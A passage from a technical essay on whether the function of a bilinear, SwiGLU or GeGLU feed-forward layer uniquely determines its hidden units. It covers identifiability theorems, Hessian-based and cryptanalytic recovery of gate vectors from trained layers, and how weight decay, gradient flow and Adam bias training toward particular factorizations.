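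Other, isolated sets of hidden units could still compute the same function. *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2022) shows that none do if the independence still holds with one more unit and the directions available to a unit determine that unit up to finitely many possibilities. Bilinear units meet the second condition when the layer has at least two outputs.

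Neither paper is about neural networks, but bilinear units satisfy the assumptions of both. For input and output widths of 1024 and up to 171,976 units, all choices of weights except a set of volume zero give a function that no other set of the same number of units can compute. The theorems use complex numbers, so for real weights they rule out complex alternatives as well as real ones.

| Result | Applies to | Most units at width 1024 |
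|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous diagonalisation | bilinear units that meet stated conditions | 512 |
| Block version of Kruskal's theorem | bilinear units that meet stated conditions | 1,022 |
| Kruskal's theorem | squared units that meet stated conditions | 1,535 |
| Blomenhofer and Casarotti with Massarenti and Mella (2022) | almost all bilinear units | 171,976 |
| Parameter count | a heuristic, with no proof | about 175,000 |

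The first three rows give conditions on particular weights that we could in principle check for a given layer. We can't tell from the fourth whether a particular trained layer belongs to the exceptional set.

The limit grows roughly as one sixth of the square of the input width, whereas real layers have only a few times as many units as inputs, so larger models are even further below it.

Other generic results for block-term decompositions don't directly apply to bilinear layers. Domanov and De Lathauwer prove uniqueness for up to 1024 rank-two blocks at this size, and Yang (2013), in *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions*, proves that there are only finitely many decompositions for up to about 209,900 blocks. Both results cover almost every choice of blocks when the blocks aren't required to be symmetric. The symmetric blocks of bilinear units form a set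 of volume zero among these choices, so they could all be exceptions.

A decomposition can be unique and still be hard to compute. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, note that computing such decompositions is NP-hard in general, although efficient algorithms exist under conditions like those in the first rows of the table. Interpretability researchers usually have the weights already, which give them one decomposition into hidden units, so they only need to know whether it is unique.

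### Stacks of layers

The discussion so far has concerned the function of a single layer, including outputs that the rest of the network may barely use. Fixing only the whole network's function leaves more room for alternative weights. Usevich and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a deep network with power activations has only finitely many sets of weights that compute its function, up to the trivial symmetries, if the same is true of the two-layer network formed by each pair of consecutive weight matrices. They conjecture that there is usually just one.

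But they also give an example in which every two-matrix part is unique but the whole network isn't. Its outputs are (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One network squares x₁ and x₂ in its first layer, then squares the sum and the difference of x₁² and x₂². Another squares x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ in its first layer, then squares x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂ in its second. The difference of those squares is the second output. So the first layer's units can point along the coordinate axes or lie at 45° to them.

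Massarenti and Mella (2025) prove that the weights of deep networks with at least two outputs are unique, but only when the activation function raises its input to a power of at least twice the layer's width minus one. For a layer of 3072 units, that power is 6143, while bilinear layers have degree two.

### Exceptions

*Spare units.* Uniqueness is always relative to a fixed number of units, and it fails if the layer has more units than its function needs. A spare unit lets us split another unit into two, because

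(g·x)(v·x)p = (g·x)((v+w)·x)p − (g·x)(w·x)p

for any vector w. Usevich and colleagues prove the equivalent result for power activations, where adding one unit to any hidden layer always creates infinitely many representations. They also show that in a network with a unique representation, the activations in each hidden layer are linearly independent functions of the input. The reason is easy to see in a bilinear layer. If some weighted sum of the units' activations is zero for every input, we can add any vector to the output vectors in those same proportions without changing the function. With 1024 inputs, this must happen once there are more than 524,800 units, since that is the number of independent quadratic polynomials.

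The units of a bilinear layer can be unique when we consider all 1024 outputs but ambiguous when we consider only ten. If we look at a 3072-unit layer's outputs along k directions, each unit has 2046 + k free parameters, and there are 524,800k equations. With 12 directions the parameters outnumber the equations, so almost every such layer belongs to a continuous family of layers with the same outputs along those directions. With 13 directions the equations outnumber the parameters, and from 21 directions on, the theorems imply that the units are unique for almost all weights. An analysis that takes one output direction at a time, as the eigenvector method of Pearce and colleagues does, therefore leaves out information needed to identify the units.

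*Parallel output vectors.* If two units have output vectors that point in the same or opposite directions, a different pair of units can replace them without changing the layer's function, as in the example x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. This holds however many outputs the layer has. If the gate and value vectors are linearly independent, the theorem on simultaneous diagonalisation still applies once we merge the two units into one block of rank four. The function then determines the merged block and all the other units, but not how to divide the block in two. The eigenvalue calculation also gives the size of each block, because a block's eigenvalue appears as many times as the block's rank.

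*Symmetric tasks.* A function can have many decompositions because of its own symmetry. The standard example is multiplying two 2×2 matrices X and Y. A bilinear layer can do this with eight inputs, the entries of X and Y, and four outputs, the entries of the product. The schoolbook method uses eight units, two for each output, since the entry in row i and column j is xᵢ₁y₁ⱼ + xᵢ₂y₂ⱼ. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven. Two of his products, x₁₁(y₁₂ − y₂₂) and (x₁₁ + x₁₂)y₂₂, add up to the top-right entry, x₁₁y₁₂ + x₁₂y₂₂, and each is also used in one other entry.

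Neither method is unique, even among layers with the same number of units. For any invertible 2×2 matrix M, XY = (XM⁻¹)(MY). We can therefore apply either method to XM⁻¹ and MY and get the same output from different units. For the schoolbook method, one choice of M gives

xᵢ₁(y₁ⱼ + t·y₂ⱼ) + (xᵢ₂ − t·xᵢ₁)y₂ⱼ,

which is the same trick as in x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, now working for all four outputs at once. The schoolbook method also has parallel output vectors, since two products feed each entry and nothing else. Strassen's method has none, and its ambiguity comes from the symmetry alone. Its seven units have 126 free parameters and the layer tensor has 144 entries, so the parameter count would have predicted uniqueness.

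More generally, suppose that gradually changing the inputs, with a matching change to the outputs, leaves a function the same. Applying the change to the units gives another set of units for the same function. If the units were unique, the change could only reorder or rescale them. A change that grows gradually from nothing can't suddenly reorder them, so it would have to leave every unit in place, apart from rescaling. A function with a gradual symmetry that moves its units therefore has a continuous family of alternative sets of units. If a trained layer has learned a task with such a symmetry, the generic theorem doesn't guarantee that its units are unique, because its weights are in the exceptional set.

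### Nearly equal functions

Exact uniqueness only rules out other sets of hidden units that compute exactly the same function. Training barely distinguishes between two layers whose outputs differ very slightly, since their losses are practically the same. The loss also depends only on outputs on the training data, which don't fill the input space, so layers that compute different functions can still agree on all the training data.

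Units that are unique in the exact sense can be almost arbitrary in practice. For example, the units x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ are unique if their output vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), because these aren't parallel. But if we switch to the units with t = 1, the first output stays the same and the second changes by only 0.01·x₂x₃. The first unit's gate vector and the second unit's value vector have both turned by 45°, yet the error could be too small to affect the loss. So in practice it matters how far the output vectors are from parallel, which a yes-or-no theorem doesn't measure.

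Borsoi and colleagues call the computation of these decompositions ill-posed. One reason is that the best approximation with a given number of units may not exist. For example, a layer needs three units to output exactly x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₂, but two can come as close as we like. Suppose one unit computes (x₁ + 0.01x₃)(x₂ + 0.01x₄) with the output vector (100, 1), and the other computes x₁x₂ with the output vector (−100, 0). The large terms cancel, leaving the desired output with errors of about 1%. Replacing 0.01 with 0.001 and 100 with 1000 makes the errors ten times smaller and the output vectors ten times longer. There is no best pair of units, because a pair with larger, nearly cancelling output vectors can always do better. Two such layers can have almost identical functions and very different weights.

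The units are easier to recover when they point in nearly perpendicular directions. Borsoi and colleagues report that, in this case, efficient algorithms can recover the terms of a decomposition even from a slightly perturbed tensor. Random vectors in 1024 dimensions are close to perpendicular, but trained weights aren't random, so researchers would have to measure how well a trained layer's units resist such perturbations.

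There is at least a hint that the freedom is real in trained networks. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, trained small bilinear image classifiers with and without weight decay and added noise. Using both gave the same accuracy as using neither, but much cleaner-looking input directions. They suggest that regularisation may matter for finding interpretable weights among "the large degeneracy of weights with the same performance". Weights with the same accuracy need not compute the same function, so this is weak evidence about hidden units. But it does mean that the training method can affect which of many nearly equivalent layers we get.

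## Does a Swish or GELU gate determine the hidden units more fully?

A SwiGLU or GeGLU layer's function almost always determines its hidden units, even where a bilinear layer's function does not. Part of the reason is that every such layer contains a bilinear layer with the same weights, plus a second component that treats the gate and value vectors differently. How much this helps in practice depends on how far the gates are from linear on real inputs.

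### The bilinear layer inside a gated layer

Swish and GELU both have the form σ(z) = z·s(z), where s(z) is the fraction of z that the gate lets through. For Swish the fraction is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and for GELU it is Φ(z). In both cases s(z) + s(−z) = 1.

Now compare a layer's output f at an input x and at its opposite, −x. Each unit's product (g·x)(v·x) is the same at both inputs, as in a bilinear layer. The gate lets through a fraction s(g·x) at x and the remaining fraction at −x. So the two outputs add up to the full bilinear layer:

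f(x) + f(−x) = Σ (g·x)(v·x)p.

For example, the SwiGLU unit with g = (1, 2) and v = (3, −1) gives 5.72 at the input (1, 1) and 0.28 at (−1, −1). These add up to 6, the bilinear unit's output.

Any function is the sum of an even part, ½(f(x) + f(−x)), which is the same at x and −x, and an odd part, ½(f(x) − f(−x)), which changes sign. For Swish, the corresponding identity is

σ(z) = z/2 + (z/2)tanh(z/2).

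The first term makes the layer's even part exactly half of a bilinear layer with the same g, v and p. The second makes its odd part ½ Σ h(g·x)(v·x)p, with h(z) = z·tanh(z/2). Since h(−z) = h(z), negating any gate vector leaves the odd part unchanged, so the gates' signs affect only the even part. The same is true of GELU with h(z) = z·erf(z/√2), where erf is the error function, and of ReLU with h(z) = |z|. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* uses this split to recover weights, and notes that it also holds for the approximate GELU in Google's Gemma models. The split requires a layer without bias terms, because with a bias the gate's input at −x is no longer the negative of its input at x.

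The odd part can remove a bilinear layer's ambiguity. The earlier family of units (x₁ + t·x₃)x₂ + x₃(x₄ − t·x₂) computes x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ for every t. With Swish applied to the gates, which are the first factor in each product, the versions with t = 0 and t = 1 are different functions. At the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the output is 0.73 for t = 0 and 1.03 for t = 1. At the opposite input, the outputs are 0.27 and −0.03. For each t, the outputs at the two inputs add up to 1, so the even parts agree, but the odd parts don't.

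### Three regimes of the gate

The table gives the percentage of g·x that the gate lets through.

| g·x | Swish | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.003% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 2.3% |
| −0.5 | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| near 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 97.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.997% |

The unit behaves like a bilinear unit at half strength when g·x is near zero and at full strength when g·x is strongly positive. When g·x is strongly negative, the unit is nearly off. GELU moves between these regimes over a narrower range of g·x than Swish does.

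If we multiply an input by a large number, every gate with nonzero g·x becomes strongly positive or strongly negative. The layer then acts like a bilinear layer containing only its open units, those with positive g·x. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for SwiGLU. As one input coordinate grows, the output approaches the square of that coordinate times a fixed vector, and only units whose gate vector has a positive entry at that coordinate contribute to the fixed vector.

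At large scale, a gated layer is therefore a patchwork of bilinear layers, each with its own set of open units. The patches meet at the planes where g·x = 0 for some unit. There is no border at v·x = 0 because v·x doesn't pass through the activation function. Within a patch, the units can be as ambiguous as those of any bilinear layer, but the borders determine the directions of the gate vectors.

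Trained gates occupy all three regimes. *Mixture-of-Channels* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that about 70% of gate projections in LLaMA-2 are negative, and concluded that about 70% of the Swish outputs are close to zero. But not all of these units are off. Swish still passes more than a third of a gate projection of −0.5, and the result is then multiplied by v·x, which can be large.

The other extreme is the few tokens on which an early feed-forward layer produces enormous outputs. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) observed that Swish leaves the gate projections of these tokens almost unchanged in Llama 2 7B, so the layer is approximately bilinear, but this doesn't hold for most models. Mao and colleagues compared the vector of gate projections before and after Swish on such tokens in six models. If Swish changed nothing, the cosine similarity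 between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. They were 0.97 and 0.81 in Llama 2 7B, but 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A patch in which many units are off fits the Qwen numbers better than a full bilinear layer does.

### Why the function determines the units

The patchwork leads to a stronger uniqueness result than those for bilinear layers. It applies to a SwiGLU or GeGLU layer with m units and no biases, assuming that every unit has nonzero weights and no two gate vectors point in the same or opposite directions.

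1. Choose a unit with gate g, and move far from the origin in a direction that is perpendicular to g but not to any other gate. Every other gate is now strongly positive or strongly negative, so the other units together contribute a quadratic polynomial, apart from a vanishingly small error. Only the chosen unit's gate is still near zero, and its curve is not a polynomial.
2. Any other layer that computes the same function must have the same curve there, so it must have a gate parallel to g. This is true of each of the m gates, so no layer with fewer than m units can compute the function. A layer with exactly m units must have one gate parallel to each of the original gates.
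3. The width of the curve gives the length of g. Its height, which varies as we move along the plane, gives the matrix pvᵀ. Only the sign of g is still unknown, because σ(z) and σ(−z) differ by z, and this difference disappears into the quadratic polynomial.
4. Negating the gates of a group of units changes the function by the sum of the group's bilinear terms (g·x)(v·x)p. The signs are therefore fixed unless some group has bilinear terms that add up to zero.

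Almost all choices of weights satisfy these conditions, so almost every SwiGLU or GeGLU layer determines its hidden units up to trivial symmetries. This holds for any number of units, even with a single output, whereas a bilinear layer with a single output almost never determines its units. The function also determines the smallest number of units that can compute it. For a ReGLU layer, the argument works with a crease in place of the curve, but it leaves the length of g undetermined, because rescaling another of the unit's weight vectors can offset any change in that length.

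Step 4 can fail. In the layer σ(x₁)x₂ − σ(x₂)x₁, the bilinear terms x₁x₂ and −x₂x₁ cancel, so negating both gates leaves the layer unchanged, although negating only one changes it. Spare units are still a problem because, as in a bilinear layer, we can split a unit's value vector between two units. These have the same gate, so the layer no longer satisfies the assumption about parallel gates.

The argument relies on an exact comparison of functions and on inputs very far from the origin. Real feed-forward layers receive normalised inputs of roughly fixed length, so on real data any evidence about the gates must come from the moderate curvature of Swish or GELU.

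### Second derivatives distinguish the gate from the value

That curvature is visible in the layer's second derivatives at ordinary inputs. Fix one output coordinate and arrange its second derivatives with respect to all pairs of input coordinates in a matrix, called the Hessian. By the product rule, one unit contributes its entry of p times

σ″(g·x)(v·x)·ggᵀ + σ′(g·x)·(gvᵀ + vgᵀ).

The matrix vvᵀ doesn't appear, because the value side is linear and has no second derivative of its own.

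In a bilinear layer, σ″ is 0 and σ′ is 1, so a hidden unit's Hessian is just gvᵀ + vgᵀ, which is the same at every input and doesn't change when we exchange g and v. With Swish or GELU, the gate vector g also appears alone, in a ggᵀ term, and the sizes of the two terms vary differently as x changes.

If g and v are not parallel, any combination a·ggᵀ + b(gvᵀ + vgᵀ) of one unit's two terms has rank two unless b is zero. So only multiples of ggᵀ have rank one, which identifies g as the gate.

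With many units, the Hessians at all inputs and outputs are combinations of 2m matrices, two from each unit. If we collect enough Hessians, we can look for rank-one matrices among their combinations and expect to find the gates. But this search can also turn up false gates. Suppose that one unit's value vector equals another unit's gate vector, so v₁ = g₂. Then for every number t,

(g₁ + t·g₂)(g₁ + t·g₂)ᵀ = g₁g₁ᵀ + t(g₁v₁ᵀ + v₁g₁ᵀ) + t²·g₂g₂ᵀ,

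so every mixture of the two gates gives a rank-one matrix. The layer's function still determines the units here if no two gates are parallel, but a search for rank-one matrices isn't enough to find them.

Theory is further along for ordinary layers without gating, where each unit contributes only multiples of ggᵀ to the Hessian. In *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*, Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022) prove that, under some assumptions, an algorithm recovers randomly chosen weights from a finite number of queries. With D inputs, it can handle a number of units almost proportional to D². In their experiments it kept working up to about D²/2 units, where the matrices ggᵀ span all symmetric matrices and every direction looks like a gate. A gated layer uses two matrices per unit, so it would reach this point at about D²/4 units, or about 262,000 at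 an input width of 1024, far more than real layers have. Nobody seems to have proved a comparable guarantee for gated layers.

### Recovering the units of real layers

*Cryptanalytic Extraction* tests recovery on trained gated layers. It builds on *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026), which recovered weights and biases from ungated networks with activation functions such as GELU and Swish. The important result for hidden units is whether a search using only inputs and outputs finds the units that training produced or different units that compute almost the same function.

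The researchers took single feed-forward layers out of open models and treated them as black boxes. They could choose any input vector and see the output vector, and they knew the number of hidden units and the activation function. They looked for gate directions in the second derivatives, estimated the gates' lengths and the matrices pvᵀ from the odd part, and found the gates' signs from the even part. They compared the result with the true weights only afterwards. Users of a deployed model can't query a single layer this way, and the researchers don't claim an attack on complete models.

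In the main experiments, the layers ran in 64-bit arithmetic, which is much more precise than the 16-bit formats that models normally use.

- For one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, they used 256 of the 2,048 input coordinates and 128 outputs. They recovered all 8,192 gate directions, and the worst match had a cosine of 0.99993 with the true gate vector. Every sign was correct, and the median error in the gates' lengths was 0.62%.
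- For six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, with 3,072 units each, they used all 1,024 input coordinates and 128 outputs. The median error in the output ranged from 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ of the output's length. Between 84% and 97% of the entries in each weight matrix were within one rounding step of the stored value.
- For a GeGLU layer of Gemma-3-1B, they used all 1,152 inputs and outputs, and the median error was 0.49%.

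The units of these layers can be recovered from 128 outputs, which are only part of each layer's output. For a bilinear layer of these sizes, 128 outputs would also be enough in theory, so these experiments don't isolate how much the gate's activation function adds. But the method does depend on the activation function, because it identifies gates by a term that bilinear layers lack.

The results were worse when the layers ran at realistic precision. In four smaller experiments with 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, the median output error was between 0.3% and 4.6%. The median cosine between recovered and true gates was above 0.9999 in all four, but the lowest cosine was 0.05 for a Qwen layer, 0.04 for a layer of Kshana-170M and 0.26 for a layer of AMD-Llama-135M. Each of these three layers therefore had at least one recovered gate that pointed far from the true direction, even though the median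 output error was below 5%. In the fourth, a layer of T5-v1.1-small, every gate was close to correct, with a lowest cosine of 0.998. The four runs used different models and activation functions, so they don't measure the effect of precision alone.

The search's success is an empirical finding, and the researchers say they haven't ruled out other rank-one matrices in the combinations they search. The uniqueness argument above shows that there is only one right answer for almost all weights, but not that a search with rounded numbers will find it. The researchers also ran the experiment only once for each layer.

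The experiments are also limited by their inputs, whose coordinates were drawn independently from a normal distribution at scales chosen to put the gates into different regimes. Natural text produces inputs with strong correlations between coordinates, and some gates may stay in one regime for nearly all of them. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that a trained layer's full function determines its units, but much less evidence about whether its behaviour on text alone does.

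### Opposite gates and short gates

The uniqueness argument excludes parallel gates for a reason. Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z for Swish and GELU, two units with opposite gates can add up to one bilinear unit:

σ(g·x)(v·x)p − σ(−g·x)(v·x)p = (g·x)(v·x)p.

The first unit has weights (g, v, p) and the second has (−g, v, −p). Four SwiGLU units can therefore compute x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ exactly in infinitely many ways, one for each value of t. Similarly, a SwiGLU layer with 3,072 units can reproduce any bilinear layer with 1,536 units, including all of that layer's ambiguities.

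Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) give a general theory of this kind of cancellation in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*. They study weighted sums of shifted and stretched copies of an activation function that add up to a constant, and show how these produce different ungated networks that compute the same function. They leave out sums that add up to a sloping line, such as σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so their theorems don't cover this symmetry of Swish and GELU.

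Exactly opposite gates would be a coincidence in a trained layer, unless training favours them. Nearly opposite gates would also make the units hard to determine. *Cryptanalytic Extraction* linked two units in Qwen3-0.6B whenever the absolute cosine between their gates was above 0.45, so opposite gates were linked too. The largest linked groups contained about 100 units, but most units had no links, so most can't belong to an exactly or nearly opposite pair.

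A layer can also be nearly bilinear without any pairs, if its gate vectors are short. Suppose we multiply a bilinear unit's g by 0.01, multiply its p by 200 to compensate, and put Swish on the gate. As long as the original g·x stays between −5 and 5, Swish receives a number between −0.05 and 0.05 and outputs between 48.75% and 51.25% of it, so the unit's output is within 2.5% of the bilinear unit's. Doing this to the versions of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ with t = 0 and t = 1 gives two SwiGLU layers whose functions are nearly the same, although one of their gates differs by 45°. Each layer's exact function determines its units, but a small amount of noise would hide the difference between the two functions.

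The length of a gate vector relative to its inputs controls how much the activation function helps determine the hidden units. Very short gate vectors make a unit nearly bilinear, and very long ones make it nearly a ReGLU unit.

Pearce and colleagues tried making a trained model's gated layers fully bilinear. They used a version of Swish with an adjustable parameter β, z/(1 + e^(−βz)), which is ordinary Swish at β = 1 and z/2 at β = 0. Lowering β has the same effect as shortening g and lengthening p by the same factor. They lowered β from 1 to 0 in the language model TinyLlama-1.1B over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained it for another 280 million. Its loss ended up about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept its Swish gates. The gate's curvature therefore helps this model, but the model does only modestly worse without it, at least after retraining. They tried only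 one schedule, and the loss was still improving relative to the copy, so the eventual gap might be smaller.

### Do models need the nearly bilinear regime?

Swish keeps growing as g·x increases, and a unit is closest to a full-strength bilinear unit in this open positive tail. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) tested a layer without this tail, MemGLU, which replaces Swish with a multiple of tanh(z)/cosh(z). This function peaks at z ≈ 0.88 and then falls towards zero.

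Small language models with about 9 million and 30 million parameters were trained three times with each layer type. MemGLU's loss on held-out text was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's in the smaller models and 0.12% higher in the larger ones. So models of this size don't need the tail if they are trained without it.

Models trained with Swish rely on it. Ge and colleagues changed the gates of their trained SwiGLU models wherever g·x was above 0.88, without retraining, and measured how much the loss increased.

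| Change to gates above 0.88 | Loss increase, 9M parameters | Loss increase, 30M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the gate at its value at 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Let the gate decay smoothly | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Set the gate to zero | 0.40 | 0.96 |

Only 2.7% of gate projections in the smaller SwiGLU models and 5.0% in the larger ones were above 0.88, but they produced 49% and 55% of the total squared activation. These shares of squared activation depend on the arbitrary scale of each unit's v, so their exact values aren't very informative. The increases in loss don't depend on that scale. Also, not all of the region above 0.88 is close to bilinear. Swish lets through only 71% of g·x at 0.88 and doesn't reach 98% until g·x is about 4.

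MemGLU's gate function also differs from Swish in being odd, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z). A MemGLU layer without biases therefore gives the same output at x and −x, as a bilinear layer does. Negating both g and v changes nothing, so the function doesn't determine the gate's sign. It does still determine which of g and v is the gate, because only the gate is curved. If MemGLU really matches SwiGLU, then good predictions don't require the difference between an open and a closed gate that gives a SwiGLU unit's gate its natural sign.

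The evidence for that is limited to very small models with short training runs. MemGLU beat SwiGLU in all three runs at the smaller size but lost all three at the larger size, where each model was trained on about 500 million tokens. The trained models also depended more on the tail as size increased, so the result may not carry over to models with billions of parameters.

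## Does training favour one factorization over another?

When several sets of hidden units can compute the same layer function, training might arrive at one of them by chance, or it might favour units of a certain kind. The influence of weight decay is the easiest to calculate.

### The cost of a unit under weight decay

Weight decay adds a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Trivial symmetries change this sum without changing the function. In a bilinear unit, rescaling can change the lengths of g, v and p in any way that keeps their product c = |g||v||p| fixed. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means,

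|g|² + |v|² + |p|² ≥ 3(|g|²|v|²|p|²)^(1/3) = 3c^(2/3),

with equality when all three vectors have length c^(1/3). A bilinear unit with balanced lengths therefore costs 3c^(2/3). This is a case of a rule in *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025), which shows that a squared penalty on D factors acts like a penalty on their product raised to the power 2/D.

Since the exponent 2/3 is less than 1, the penalty is lower when a function is concentrated in few units. Splitting a bilinear unit into two identical units of half the strength raises the penalty by 26%, and splitting it into eight doubles it. A ReLU unit has only two vectors and a penalty of at least 2|g||p|, so splitting it doesn't raise the penalty. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) compares the ReLU penalty to the lasso, a penalty on absolute values that drives many of them to zero. By the same comparison, the penalty favours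 using few units more strongly in a bilinear layer than in a ReLU layer.

A ReGLU unit has the same minimum sum of squared weights as a bilinear unit. In a SwiGLU or GeGLU unit, only v and p can be rescaled against each other, so the minimum is |g|² + 2|v||p|. Splitting such a unit into two with the same gate adds at least |g|² to the minimum.

Under this formula, very short gates also lead to a large weight-decay penalty. The nearly bilinear SwiGLU unit discussed earlier has g multiplied by 0.01 and p by 200. If all three vectors originally had length 1, its penalty is at least 400, compared with 3 for the bilinear unit it approximates. Weight decay therefore discourages the very short gates that make different SwiGLU units hardest to tell apart.

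### Two examples

For x² − y², the single unit (x+y)(x−y) has |g| = |v| = √2 and |p| = 1, so c = 2 and the penalty is 3 × 2^(2/3) ≈ 4.76. The two units x·x and −y·y each have c = 1, so their penalties add up to 6.

Computing this function with one unit gives the smallest possible sum of c^(2/3). For a single output, a unit's c is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of its interaction matrix. The full matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the c values of any set of units that computes the function must add up to at least 2. For a fixed total, the sum of c^(2/3) is smallest when one unit has the whole total.

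For x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, weight decay narrows the choice of factorization but doesn't settle it. The units x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ each have a penalty of 3. Replacing x₁ with x₁ + t·x₃ and x₄ with x₄ − t·x₂ gives the same function, but each unit then has c = √(1+t²), and the total penalty is 6(1+t²)^(1/3). This is 7.56 at t = 1 and about 129 at t = 100, so weight decay favours t = 0 among these factorizations.

But we can also rotate the pairs (x₁, x₃) and (x₂, x₄) through the same angle. At 45°, the units are

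½(x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄) and ½(x₃ − x₁)(x₄ − x₂),

which still add up to x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Every gate and value vector keeps its length, so the cost is still 6.

No pair of units has a smaller weight-decay penalty. With both output weights scaled to 1, a pair can compute the function only if the 4×4 matrix with rows g₁, v₁, g₂ and v₂ has determinant 1 or −1. A determinant is never larger than the product of the row lengths, so the two units' c values multiply to at least 1, and their total penalty is at least 6. It can equal 6 only if the four vectors are perpendicular. A second rotation, which mixes x₁ with x₄ and x₂ with x₃, also preserves the function and the lengths. So weight decay cuts the four-dimensional family of alternative pairs to a two-dimensional one, in which every pair has the same penalty.

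These minimum penalties describe the optimum, which training may not reach. AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, shrinks the weights separately from its gradient step, so it doesn't exactly minimise the loss plus a sum of squares. The penalty is also small, so a slightly better fit to the data can outweigh it.

### Learning one component at a time

Gradient descent can favour solutions that use few units even without weight decay, if the weights start small. *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization* (Razin, Maman and Cohen, 2021) studies tensor completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a multi-way array. Its model is a sum of many components, each the product of N vectors, one per axis of the array. The paper analyses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

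Under gradient flow, the squared lengths of the vectors in a component all change at the same rate. If the vectors start with equal lengths, they keep them, and the component's size c (the product of the lengths) follows

dc/dt = Nγc^(2−2/N).

Here γ measures how well the component's direction matches the direction that would reduce the loss fastest. The rate formula holds for any smooth loss, so it also applies to a bilinear layer, where each unit is a component with N = 3 and grows at a rate of 3γc^(4/3).

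Because the exponent is above 1, larger units have a growing advantage. Suppose two units have the same constant γ and start at c = 0.000008 and c = 0.000001. When the first reaches 1, the second has only reached about 0.0000075, so the ratio between them has risen from 8 to more than 130,000. By then the first unit may have fitted what both were growing towards, in which case the second would grow little more. With only two factors, as in a ReLU unit, the same calculation gives exponential growth, and the ratio would stay at 8.

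Razin and colleagues proved that if one component starts far enough ahead of the others, a small enough initialisation makes the whole model behave like a single component for any chosen length of training. They also tested a case without that assumption, training a model with 1,000 components on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries of a 10×10×10×10 array built from five components. With a small initialisation, only five of the model's components grew substantially.

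Ge, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition*, obtained a more detailed result for a simpler task. They fitted their model to the entire target, a four-way array built from perpendicular components. In simulations, gradient flow found these components one by one, from largest to smallest. They proved this for a modified procedure with a small weight penalty and occasional random restarts of model components that are still small. As part of the proof, they showed that any model component that grows past a threshold must point almost exactly along one of the true components.

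This is encouraging for hidden units, because training recovers the individual components as well as their sum. It also suggests a way for training to avoid spare units. But an array built from perpendicular components in this way has only one such decomposition, so the result doesn't show which one training would reach if there were several.

For x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, training favours no factorization over its rotated versions if the inputs and the initial weights both come from standard normal distributions. Rotating the pairs (x₁, x₃) and (x₂, x₄) by the same angle changes neither the function nor these distributions. Gradient descent behaves the same way on rotated versions of the problem, so every angle is equally likely, and the random initialisation determines which one training reaches.

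Transformer training differs greatly from these settings. The feed-forward layers receive inputs that change as earlier layers learn, their initial weights are not close to zero, and the optimizer usually isn't gradient descent.

### Adam's preference for particular axes

Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its path depends on the axes we use to write the weights. Suppose a gate vector's gradient is (1, 0.2) along x₁ and x₃. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If we describe the same problem in axes rotated by 45°, the gradient is about (0.57, 0.85), and Adam's first step again moves both weights equally. Converted back to the original axes, that step points along (1, 0) instead of (1, 1).

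The same thing happens when we mix the weights of different hidden units, so Adam singles out the hidden axes as well as the input axes. But it doesn't necessarily align weights with them. In the example, Adam's step in the original axes pointed further from an axis than the gradient did.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) reports that when two transformers differ only by a rotation that leaves the function unchanged, they diverge from the first training step under Adam. The same happened with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model's weight matrices.

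Singh also found that Adam lacks gradient descent's bias towards low-rank solutions from small initialisations, which weakens the case for applying the tensor results to language models. According to the growth formula, a small bilinear unit grows slowly under gradient descent because the gradient of each of its vectors is proportional to the product of the lengths of the other two. Adam divides by the size of the gradient, which removes most of this effect. In Singh's experiments, making coordinates share a single estimate of gradient size gradually restored the low-rank bias.

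Other experiments show that the choice of axes can affect how well a model learns. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam performed worse after some random rotations of the model's parameters, and that the damage grew as the rotations mixed larger groups of weights. One narrow kind of rotation did no harm. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, found that even a small rotation of the data can make Adam learn a straight decision boundary that is worse than gradient descent's, instead of the better, curved one it would otherwise learn.

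None of this work measured whether the hidden units of a feed-forward layer become more meaningful under Adam. Muon, a newer optimizer, could be used to test this because it is equivariant to rotations, as Singh shows. If Adam causes much of the alignment between units and features, models trained with Muon should have less of it.

### Units that settle on one frequency

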